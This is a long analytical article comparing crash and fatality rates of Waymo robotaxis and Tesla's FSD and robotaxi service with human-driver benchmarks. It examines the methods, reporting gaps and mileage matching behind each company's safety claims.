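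Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11713* gives Waymo's account of the Tempe crash. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph and slowing to turn right into a car park, giving way to a pedestrian, when the motorcycle hit its rear left corner. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) gives the exact date, which the federal report leaves out. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* cautions that federal crash reports like this one may be incomplete or unverified.

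*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the Dallas crash happened late on a Friday night on Maple Avenue. *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026) also reports the death. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the fullest account, drawing on information from Waymo and the police. The Waymo was going about 24 mph when it detected a man entering the road on the far side, about 150 feet ahead, and began to slow down. An SUV going about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone hit him and threw him some 30 feet into the Waymo's lane. By then the Waymo had slowed to about 5 mph. The man hit its left rear side and later died in hospital.

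Dallas police said that nobody was at fault. If everyone counted only at-fault deaths, this one would not count against Waymo, the SUV's driver or the pedestrian, so it would be missing from the figures. Koopman had raised this problem before the crash.

The mileage also has to cover the same places and dates as the crashes. Waymo's total of 271.3 million driverless miles runs to the end of June 2026 and covers five areas, not including Dallas. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week by then, so its cars had probably covered at least 293 million miles by the day of the Dallas crash. The human figures in the table use Piper's 56 million miles for each vehicle in a fatal crash, and 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. They would be about 13% smaller at the lower national death rate of 2025.

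| | To September 2025 | To June 2026 | To 7 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless miles | 127 million | 271.3 million | about 293 million |
| Waymo cars in fatal crashes | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over the same distance | 2.3 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Waymo's fractional deaths | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Deaths from average human driving over the same distance | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
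| Deaths in crashes blamed on a Waymo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Dallas crash doubled Waymo's fractional total because it involved only two vehicles, but it raised the number of Waymo cars in fatal crashes by half. The last column is also slightly unfair to Waymo because it counts miles only up to the day of a death.

Even the mismatched comparison in Zipper's article no longer makes Waymo look worse. Three deaths in 293 million miles is one per 98 million miles, compared with one per 91 million miles of American driving in 2025. With so few deaths, one more fatal crash could make Waymo look worse again.

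There may already have been a fatal crash involving two Waymo cars. On 16 November, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported that a crash between two Waymo cars had left one person with life-threatening injuries. If that person dies within 30 days of the crash, it will count as one death and one fatal crash, but two Waymo cars in fatal crashes.

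## Matching human drivers to the roads the robotaxis use

Human crash rates vary so much between places that comparing a robotaxi fleet with the national average can make the fleet look safer or more dangerous than it is. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) compares fatal crashes in the 50 most populous American urban areas. On ordinary streets, drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. A fleet that matched the national average would have about three times the fatal crash rate of human drivers in Boston, but only about a third of the rate in Memphis.

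Fatal crash rates also depend on the type of road. Across the 50 areas, the rate on ordinary streets was 2.3 times the rate on freeways. Suppose people drive half their miles on each, and a robotaxi fleet uses only ordinary streets. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers on those streets would have a rate 39% above the human average, because that average includes the safer freeway miles.

The RAVE checklist, the guidelines for such studies, is meant to prevent these mismatches. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), researchers following it should define crashes and mileage the same way for both groups, and account for geography, road type and the conditions in which the automated cars operate. Teoh and colleagues add that one of its key recommendations is to reconcile what companies must report with what human drivers do report. Waymo and the Insurance Institute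 for Highway Safety both try to meet this standard, in different ways.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and state mileage figures for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles so far.

Crash rates also vary within a county, and robotaxis spend more of their time in crowded districts than most drivers do. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, who all work for Waymo, developed a way to adjust for this. It divides the map into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each one by the share of Waymo's miles driven there:

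human benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles × human crash rate)

Suppose people do 20% of their driving downtown, where they have 8 crashes per million miles, and 80% in suburbs, where they have 2. Their average is 3.2 crashes per million miles. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown and the rest in suburbs, the right benchmark is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2, or 6.2, nearly twice the average. This weighting doesn't account for routes within each area, so the benchmark stays the same even if robotaxis avoid difficult left turns or keep to slower streets.

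The last step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo multiplies the human injury rate by 100/68, or 1.47. It doesn't correct the rate for serious injuries, or the rate for airbag deployments, because nobody has estimated how many of those deployments go unreported. Waymo's own injury rate needs no correction, since the company must report any crash in which somebody alleges an injury. Waymo acknowledges that reporting probably differs between cities, so a national correction could be too high or too low for any one of them.

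These are the results up to June 2026, in crashed vehicles per million miles:

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Serious injury or worse, Waymo / human | Any injury, Waymo / human | Difference, any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 271.3 | 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 3.77 | −82% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.56 / 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 2.49 | −65% |
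| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.52 / 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.81 / 6.44 | −87% |

For serious injury or worse, the overall reduction is 95%. These were still Waymo's latest figures on 25 November 2026. Loupia (2026) reported them in September under the headline *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* ("Waymo says it avoided 841 injuries in 271 million miles driven"). The 841 are crashes with at least one injury, so a crash that hurt three people would count once.

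The reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed as Waymo's mileage has grown. It was 80% at 7.1 million miles, according to Jang's review of earlier studies. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) repeated the comparison at 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types.

The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, which it reports as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

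San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but about 59% of the 841 avoided crashes (calculated from the table), because the human injury rate there is so high. The total therefore depends heavily on that rate being correct.

### The hours after midnight

Waymo's main figures don't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data it uses are annual averages. This probably makes its cars look worse than they should, since Waymo says the share of their driving done overnight is four times that of human drivers.

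*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used traffic data from the company Inrix to estimate human mileage by hour. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times the average at weekends, depending on the place and the kind of crash. Only 1.5% of human driving happens in those hours, so they barely affect the overall average.

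People who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Compared with these drivers, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%). By Waymo's count, its cars avoided 359 injury crashes, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

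### The Insurance Institute's comparison

Waymo corrects for unreported crashes by raising the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues instead removed the robotaxi crashes that people would not have reported. They read the descriptions of 736 incidents on public roads in which a Level 4 system was driving. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

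At least two of the three researchers had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed any case they still disagreed on. They always treated a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed. They usually judged that nobody would have reported a crash if somebody complained of pain but left the scene. They counted "maybe" as "yes", which makes robotaxis look worse.

The researchers checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the federal reports. Such signs appeared in 68% of the crashes they marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". Their coding is subjective, but it reflects real differences between the crashes.

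They judged that 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents met the test, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) below the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's injury crash rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% below the human rate of 1.49.

The result depends heavily on leaving out the minor incidents. If the researchers had counted all 372 incidents, Waymo's rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate. But a few misjudged incidents can't explain the result. For Waymo to match human drivers, 203 of its incidents would have had to be reportable, which would mean the researchers wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 they left out. Counting only the 25 definite cases would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human rate.

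| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | All reportable crashes, Waymo / human | Difference | Injury crashes, Waymo / human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 / 4.63 | −76% | 0.25 / 1.33 | −81% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 / 2.40 | −35% | 0.31 / 1.27 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 / 4.01 | −71% | 0.39 / 1.73 | −77% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 / 3.48 | +3% | 0.00 / 1.42 | −100% |

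Austin is the only city where Waymo's overall crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 3% higher. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's summary of the study, gives 4% instead of 3% because of rounding. The exact figure is 3.6%.

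The 35% reduction in San Francisco is also uncertain, because with 25 Waymo crashes the data are consistent with anything from 4% to 58%. The recorded crash rate for human drivers there may also be too low. In the San Francisco area, 53% of the human-driven vehicles in police-reported crashes were in one that caused an injury, compared with 44% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. One likely reason is that police record fewer of the minor crashes around San Francisco. Arizona's lower reporting threshold for property damage, $300 against $1,000 in California, may explain some of the difference with Phoenix but not the difference with Los Angeles.

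The institute matched human drivers to the robotaxis' roads less closely than Waymo did. It used whole urban areas, without weighting by district or time of day. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. A larger share of Waymo's crashes also happened in the dark (41% against 27%). No mileage data exist for these conditions, so the institute couldn't determine how much these differences affected the rates.

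The overall human rate weights each city by human mileage, so Los Angeles counts for far more than its share of Waymo's driving. Weighting the cities by Waymo's mileage instead lowers the reductions only slightly, from 68% to 67% for all crashes and from 81% to 79% for injury crashes.

### Two human injury rates for San Francisco

For people driving on ordinary streets in San Francisco, the institute gives an injury rate of 1.27 per million miles. Waymo gives a rate of 6.71 for the same kind of driving, more than five times as high.

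| | Insurance Institute | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The whole urban area, including Oakland | Counties where Waymo operates, weighted by where its cars drive |
| Human vehicles | All types | Passenger vehicles |
| Human injury crashes | In police records | In police records, multiplied by 1.47 |
| Waymo's injury crashes | Those a reasonable person would have reported | Any with an alleged injury |
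| Waymo's miles | 2022 to 2024 | To June 2026 |
| Human injury rate | 1.27 | 6.71 |
| Waymo's injury rate | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Difference | −76% | −90% |

The correction for unreported injuries is the only part of the gap whose size is known exactly. Without it, Waymo's figure would be 4.56, still 3.6 times the institute's.

The period explains very little of the difference, because the institute's yearly rates for San Francisco were all far below 4.56. They were 1.39 in both 2022 and 2023, and 1.09 in 2024. The drop in 2024 may not be real, since the number of vehicles in injury crashes hardly changed that year while the official mileage rose by 29%. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage. If the mileage had stayed at the 2023 level, the three-year rate would have been about 1.4.

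That leaves the area and the weighting as the most likely explanations for most of the gap. San Francisco is a small, dense part of a large region. Suppose a tenth of the region's driving on ordinary streets was in the city, with 4.5 injury crashes per million miles, and the rest of the region had a rate of 0.9. The regional average would be 1.26, almost exactly what the institute found. Those numbers are invented, but the example shows that both benchmarks could be correct.

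The other cities support this explanation:

| City | Institute's human injury rate | Waymo's human injury rate | Waymo's rate without the correction | Remaining ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.0 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.6 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 3.6 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks are almost the same once the correction is removed, though other differences might happen to cancel out there. If Waymo's general method inflated human crash rates, it should do so in all four cities, so the large gap in San Francisco must have a more local cause.

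The effect of using a smaller area is harder to separate from the effect of weighting within it. Scanlon and colleagues' factor of 1.41 to 1.71 combines place and time, and their summary has no separate figure for San Francisco. Even a factor of 1.71 would explain less than half of the remaining gap. Some of the rest could come from the institute's data. California's crash records often lack coordinates, so its researchers matched many crashes to the region by place name and may have missed some. Waymo publishes data on human crashes, human miles and its own miles for each small area, so an outside researcher could measure the effect of weighting directly.

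Waymo does better than human drivers on either benchmark. In the institute's data, Waymo had five injury crashes in San Francisco, where human drivers would have had about 20. Even allowing for chance, the reduction is at least 43%.

A harsher test compares Waymo's broad count of its own injury crashes with the institute's lower human rates. This is unfair to Waymo because it counts every alleged injury for the robotaxis but only police-recorded injuries for human drivers, and it doesn't adjust for which districts the robotaxis use. Waymo's injury rate is still 47% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 53% lower across the four cities. So Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers with either benchmark, but the choice affects whether it has about half as many or about a fifth as many.

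Airbag deployments provide another check, since they involve no correction for underreporting. Waymo's human benchmark for these crashes is 1.93 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.32 in Phoenix, a much smaller difference than for injuries. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.32, which is 84% below the city's human benchmark and 76% below the Phoenix one.

### Which human drivers

Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers on the road, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace a typical mix of driving. Teoh and colleagues point out that this benchmark reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could, and that a fleet with a lower crash rate isn't necessarily "safe".

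Robotaxis may not replace a typical mix of drivers, though. Many people driving at 2 a.m. on a Sunday have been drinking, so a benchmark matched by time includes more drunk drivers than an ordinary one. The benefit of a Waymo ride is larger than the average suggests if the passenger would otherwise have driven home drunk, and smaller if they would have taken an Uber with a sober driver. Professional drivers would be a better benchmark for the second case, but Waymo says no public data on their crashes and mileage cover the same range of outcomes.

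A second benchmark is people driving newer cars. Waymo's cars are recent models with modern safety equipment, so part of its advantage over the average driver might come from the car rather than the software. The insurance-claims study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested this by separately comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles.

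| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected, all human-driven cars | Expected, newer human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | about 75 | about 64 |
| Bodily injury | 2 | about 25 | about 20 |

The expected numbers follow from the study's percentages. When Waymo is compared with human drivers in newer cars, its reduction falls from 88% to 86% for property damage and from 92% to 90% for injuries, so newer cars explain little of the reduction. Two injury claims are too few for a precise percentage, but the property-damage result is more reliable.

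Insurance claims also avoid the problem of crashes that nobody reports to the police, but they don't show exactly where people drive. The study adjusted the human claims by zip code, and insurers usually assume that people's driving reflects where they live, whereas a robotaxi company knows exactly where its cars went.

The most demanding benchmark is a sober driver who is paying attention. Waymo calls this driver NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". The idea goes back at least to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), which argued against comparing automated cars only with drivers at their worst, because the cars would pass that test too easily.

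Nobody can calculate a crash rate per mile for attentive drivers in the usual way, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive. The same person may watch the road for ten minutes and then read a text message. Waymo therefore makes this comparison in staged tests. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes scenarios in which another road user creates a sudden danger and the software has to act urgently. Waymo then compares the software's response with that of a model of an attentive driver. These tests can show whether the software reacts well in the chosen situations, but not how often it gets into them.

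In a separate simulation, Waymo put its software into reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But replaying crashes caused by humans can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than average, so an attentive driver would need less than a fifth of the average rate to match it. A driver who never caused a crash would still be in crashes that other people caused. If one driver is mainly to blame for each two-car crash, those crashes are about half of the average driver's two-car crashes. To match Waymo, a faultless driver would also have to avoid most of the crashes that other people's mistakes would cause. Comparing Waymo with attentive drivers would therefore shrink its advantage, but probably wouldn't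 remove it.

### A method chosen by the company

Waymo chooses which outcomes to publish, how to weight the human data and which correction to apply. Its employees developed the weighting method and helped write the insurance study. They also helped write the standard, the RAVE checklist, whose lead author, John Scanlon, is a safety researcher at Waymo. Two of the institute's three researchers, Eric Teoh and David Kidd, are among the checklist's 15 authors, so the outside study isn't entirely separate from Waymo either.

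In Waymo's defence, its work is unusually easy to check. It publishes its mileage by area and the federal report number of each crash it counts, and several of the papers behind the method have been peer reviewed. The institute used different human data and handled minor crashes differently, and found nearly the same reduction in injury crashes. If Waymo's result depended on a favourable choice of method, the institute's cruder comparison should have shown a much smaller reduction.

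Both studies rely on mileage and crash descriptions that Waymo supplies. Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold for its true injury rate to equal that of human drivers.

The figure for serious injuries is more fragile. Waymo needs the police report to classify a crash as serious, and it marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one in time. Only about three Waymo crashes are classified as serious, so three more would lower the improvement from 95% to 90%. That would still be a large improvement, but critics are right to want to know how many cases are unknown.

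### Other companies and other cities

Waymo's good record is very weak evidence about other companies' cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers there. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, but Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Both companies ran Level 4 robotaxis in the same city, so a claim that "self-driving cars" are safer would have been true only of Waymo. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to Waymo and warn that the results may not apply to places where it expands later. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers".

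Waymo's software also changes over time, and the company's totals combine every version used since driverless service began, although most of the miles are recent. If an update made the cars better or worse, the change would take time to show up in a figure that covers 271 million miles. Waymo says it doesn't divide the data by version because smaller samples would give less certain results. It tests each release before using it on the road.

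When a city's crash record is short, insurers can combine its crash rate with the average for similar cities, using a "credibility weight" between 0 and 1 to set how much the city's own record counts. With a weight of 0.3, the estimate depends 30% on the city's own record and 70% on the average. Jang applied a version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The weights in this model ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so each city's estimate depended more on the average than on its own record.

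A new city's own data starts with zero weight, so the whole estimate has to come from other places. Jang's model gives more weight to cities with similar streets, junctions and numbers of pedestrians, but Waymo would have to operate in about twelve cities before anyone could tell whether this improves the predictions.

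## Checking Tesla's miles-per-crash figures

Tesla reports safety as miles driven per crash. Its main figure is for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which works on city streets and highways but, despite its name, is Level 2 driver assistance. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives Tesla's North American figures from February 2026:

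| Who is driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without those features | 855,000 |
| Average American vehicle, by Tesla's estimate | 660,000 |

A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. The FSD figure comes from 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles.

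On these figures, a Tesla with FSD on drives eight times as far between major collisions as the average vehicle. By November 2026, Tesla was claiming nine times fewer collisions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company.

### The revision of November 2025

Tesla's older quarterly reports combined FSD with Autopilot, a simpler system meant for highways. The report for the third quarter of 2025 gave 6.36 million miles per crash with the technology on and 993,000 without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025) also lists the American average from that report, 702,000 miles per crash. At the time, Tesla's executives were telling investors that FSD was ten times safer than a human driver.

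In November 2025, Tesla removed Autopilot from the main comparison and separated highways from other roads. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* describes this as a response to repeated criticism that the reports contained little information about FSD itself. Tesla lowered its claim to seven times fewer major collisions than the American average, but didn't change how it calculated that average.

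### Airbags and tow trucks

To get that average, Tesla divides the miles driven by all American vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Tesla is right to count vehicles instead of crashes. But tow trucks often remove cars whose airbags never went off, so the average includes many crashes too mild to count as major collisions for a Tesla.

Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2026) republished. When he counted only airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison, Tesla's old advantage fell from ten times to about three. The same correction would reduce the February 2026 advantage from eight times to just under three. The average American vehicle would then drive about 2 million miles between airbag crashes, nearly as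 far as a manually driven Tesla with active safety features.

Tesla defends its choice of data by pointing out that the main federal sample of police-reported crashes is mostly minor ones, while the census of fatal crashes covers only the worst. That is a good reason to use the survey of towed vehicles, but it doesn't explain why Tesla used every crash in the survey instead of only those in which airbags deployed, which the survey also records.

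Tesla also points out that many crashes go unreported to the police. This makes the comparison less favorable to Tesla, though probably not by much, because a crash that needs a tow truck is more likely than most to be reported.

The comparison for minor collisions is weaker still. Tesla has no matching federal count, so it multiplies its American average for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars. Its claim of seven times fewer minor collisions therefore rests on no separate evidence of how often other makes have them.

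### New cars and old ones

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to the Reuters investigation. Newer cars of most makes have automatic braking and blind-spot monitoring, so a new car would probably go farther between crashes than the national average even without self-driving software. In Tesla's own figures, manually driven Teslas with active safety features go 2.6 times as far between major collisions as those without, although the two groups of cars also differ in age and probably in who drives them.

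Tesla uses its oldest cars, mainly early Model S and Model X vehicles, as a stand-in for the average American vehicle. They are a poor stand-in because they have a major collision every 855,000 miles, while the average vehicle, after the airbag correction, has one about every 2 million miles.

Tesla says the "most direct and statistically valid comparison" is between its own cars with FSD on and those driven manually. This avoids comparing crashes counted by airbag deployment with crashes counted by towing, and it removes much of the difference in the cars' age. It also shows a smaller advantage for FSD. Cars with FSD on had 58% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven ones with active safety features, which means they went about 2.4 times as far between collisions.

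### Goodall's correction for road type and age

The older Autopilot reports also compared Teslas with other Teslas. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) showed how misleading that could be. Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, studied Tesla's quarterly figures from mid-2018 to early 2021, in which cars on Autopilot crashed on average 43% less often per mile than cars with only active safety features.

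But people used Autopilot mostly on fast roads. In a study of 28 cars, mainly around Boston, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of manual miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. In a separate national study that recorded volunteers' driving, people crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

Goodall used that ratio to estimate each group's crash rate if 28% of its miles were on freeways, as in the national study. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If its rate on other roads was 2.01 times its freeway rate, the two rates were 22.3 and 44.9. With 28% of miles on freeways, the overall rate becomes:

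0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

| Crashes per 100 million miles, first quarter of 2021 | Autopilot | Active safety only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla reported | 23.9 | 48.8 | −51% |
| Adjusted for road type | 38.6 | 49.5 | −22% |
| Adjusted for road type and age (approximate) | 43 | 55 | −22% |

The adjustment reduced Autopilot's average advantage over all eleven quarters from 43% to 10%. With the adjustment, Autopilot did worse than manual driving in two quarters of 2019.

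The age correction matters for comparisons with the general public. People aged 16 to 24 crash often, and they made up under 1% of Tesla owners in a 2018 survey, compared with 12% of American drivers. If Teslas had drivers of typical ages, their crash rates would be about 11% higher. Goodall applied the same correction to both groups of Teslas, so it didn't change the gap between them. He didn't compare Autopilot directly with the general public, because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

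### The same check on FSD

Tesla has since published enough data to repeat the road-type check on FSD. *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting the company's application for approval in Europe, gives North American collisions on four types of road from January to October 2025. The figures for manual driving are for cars with active safety features.

| Road | Share of miles, FSD / manual | Major collisions per million miles, FSD / manual | Difference |
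|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% / 46% | 0.118 / 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 11% / 10% | 0.144 / 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 22% / 33% | 0.383 / 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access | 4% / 11% | 0.597 / 0.999 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% / 100% | 0.200 / 0.507 | −61% |
| All roads, with FSD's miles split like manual ones | | 0.262 / 0.507 | −48% |

The last two rows are calculated from Tesla's counts. Road type explains much less of FSD's advantage than it did of Autopilot's, so the objection about road type mostly doesn't apply to the newer data.

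The 2025 figures also suggest that Goodall's correction was too favorable to Autopilot. Manually driven Teslas had 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it that year, while Goodall used a ratio of 2.01. With a ratio of 3.5, Autopilot would have crashed about a third more often than manually driven cars in 2018–2021, instead of 10% less often. This is only a rough check, because some roads with 55 mph limits aren't highways and the ratio may have changed since then.

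Road type can also mislead critics. Motorhead reports that non-highway driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026, and miles per collision fell. At the 2025 rates in the table, that shift alone would cut miles per major collision by about 6%, even if FSD drove as well as before on every road.

### When drivers switch it on

Drivers decide when to use FSD, and they may avoid it when driving is difficult. The Reuters investigation cites research showing that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. Koopman adds in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that FSD reportedly turns itself off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

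An invented example shows how much drivers' choices about when to use FSD could matter. Suppose easy miles on city streets have 0.3 major collisions per million and hard miles have 1.2, whether or not FSD is on. If 10% of FSD miles and 50% of manual miles are hard, the rates are 0.39 and 0.75. That is almost exactly the gap in Tesla's data for urban collectors, even though FSD has no safety benefit in this example. But drivers would need a very strong preference for using FSD on easy miles, because the share of hard miles has to be five times as large in manual driving. Drivers' choices probably explain part of FSD's advantage, but Tesla's data can't show how much.

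A better test would compare the crash rate over all miles driven by cars with FSD, whether it was on or off, with the rate for similar cars without it. If FSD only looked safer because drivers took over for the harder miles, the overall rate would show no improvement. The test would still need to account for who buys FSD, since Koopman suggests that its users may be older, richer or living near better roads. The European dashboard also limits its FSD figures to cars with Tesla's newest hardware, but doesn't limit its manual figures this way.

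The result could help an owner decide whether to use FSD, but it wouldn't show how the software drives alone. In its European submission, Tesla attributes its low collision rates partly to "the driver's ability to take over control".

### Which crashes count

Tesla counts a crash under FSD if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before it. The federal reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla leaves the crash out of the FSD total and presumably adds it to the manual one, which makes the gap between FSD and manual driving look bigger.

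Tesla says five seconds covers the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. Koopman replies that a surprised driver can take much longer. A 30-second window would also include some crashes that had nothing to do with FSD, so Tesla could settle the question by publishing both counts.

Some of the worst crashes may be missing from Tesla's figures. Tesla's cars report collisions automatically, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it received no data because of the damage. Missing crashes would affect the figures for driving with FSD on and with it off, so they matter most when either figure is compared with the American average.

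Tesla's safety report doesn't give deaths separately. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in the federal data for July 2026, four of them fatal. That count includes Autopilot crashes and uses the 30-second window, so dividing it by Tesla's FSD mileage would not give a valid crash rate.

Outside researchers can't resolve these problems with the public data. In a June letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect mileage, road type and the data behind companies' safety claims. They also objected that only Tesla regularly withholds details of its crashes from the federal files as confidential business information.

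### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service has a separate and much smaller record. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and human safety monitors on board. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers that first period. Fortune (2026) divided the 14 crashes by an estimated 800,000 miles to get one every 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's figure of 229,000 miles per minor collision for an average driver, which made the robotaxis appear to crash four times as often.

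That comparison has the same flaw as Tesla's, but in the opposite direction. Tesla counts an impact as a minor collision only if it nearly set off the airbags, while robotaxi companies must report much gentler scrapes to NHTSA. Tesla's robotaxi reports are better compared with Waymo's unfiltered reports, which came to 7.4 per million driverless miles in Teoh and colleagues' data. Tesla's robotaxi rate was 17.5 per million (95% confidence interval 10 to 29), more than twice as high even with monitors in the cars. But that rate relies on estimated mileage, and NHTSA changed its reporting rules between the two sets of reports.

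Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. In July it claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By Motorhead's count of the federal reports, the driverless cars had three crashes a month from May to July, so Tesla must not count some crashes as "notable".

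Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles up to September, or about 12 per million. Remote operators were driving in three of them, which makes it harder to tell how well the software drives. One of the 24 sent someone to hospital. Over 2 million miles, human drivers would have had about three injury crashes by the Insurance Institute's estimate of the human rate in Austin, or more than six by Waymo's estimate. This doesn't support Motorhead's headline that Tesla's robotaxis have become less safe than humans, but one injury crash is too few to show that they are safer.

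Tesla published a robotaxi safety report in October, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026) ("Tesla publishes first safety report on driverless ride-hailing"), a machine-written brief. Tesla reported 3.1 million miles with no injuries or airbag deployments, compared with nine injury crashes and four airbag crashes expected of human drivers. The claim of no injuries conflicts with the crash in Motorhead's count. The mileage includes California, where Motorhead says Tesla can't offer paid driverless rides, so some of those miles may have had a human at the wheel.

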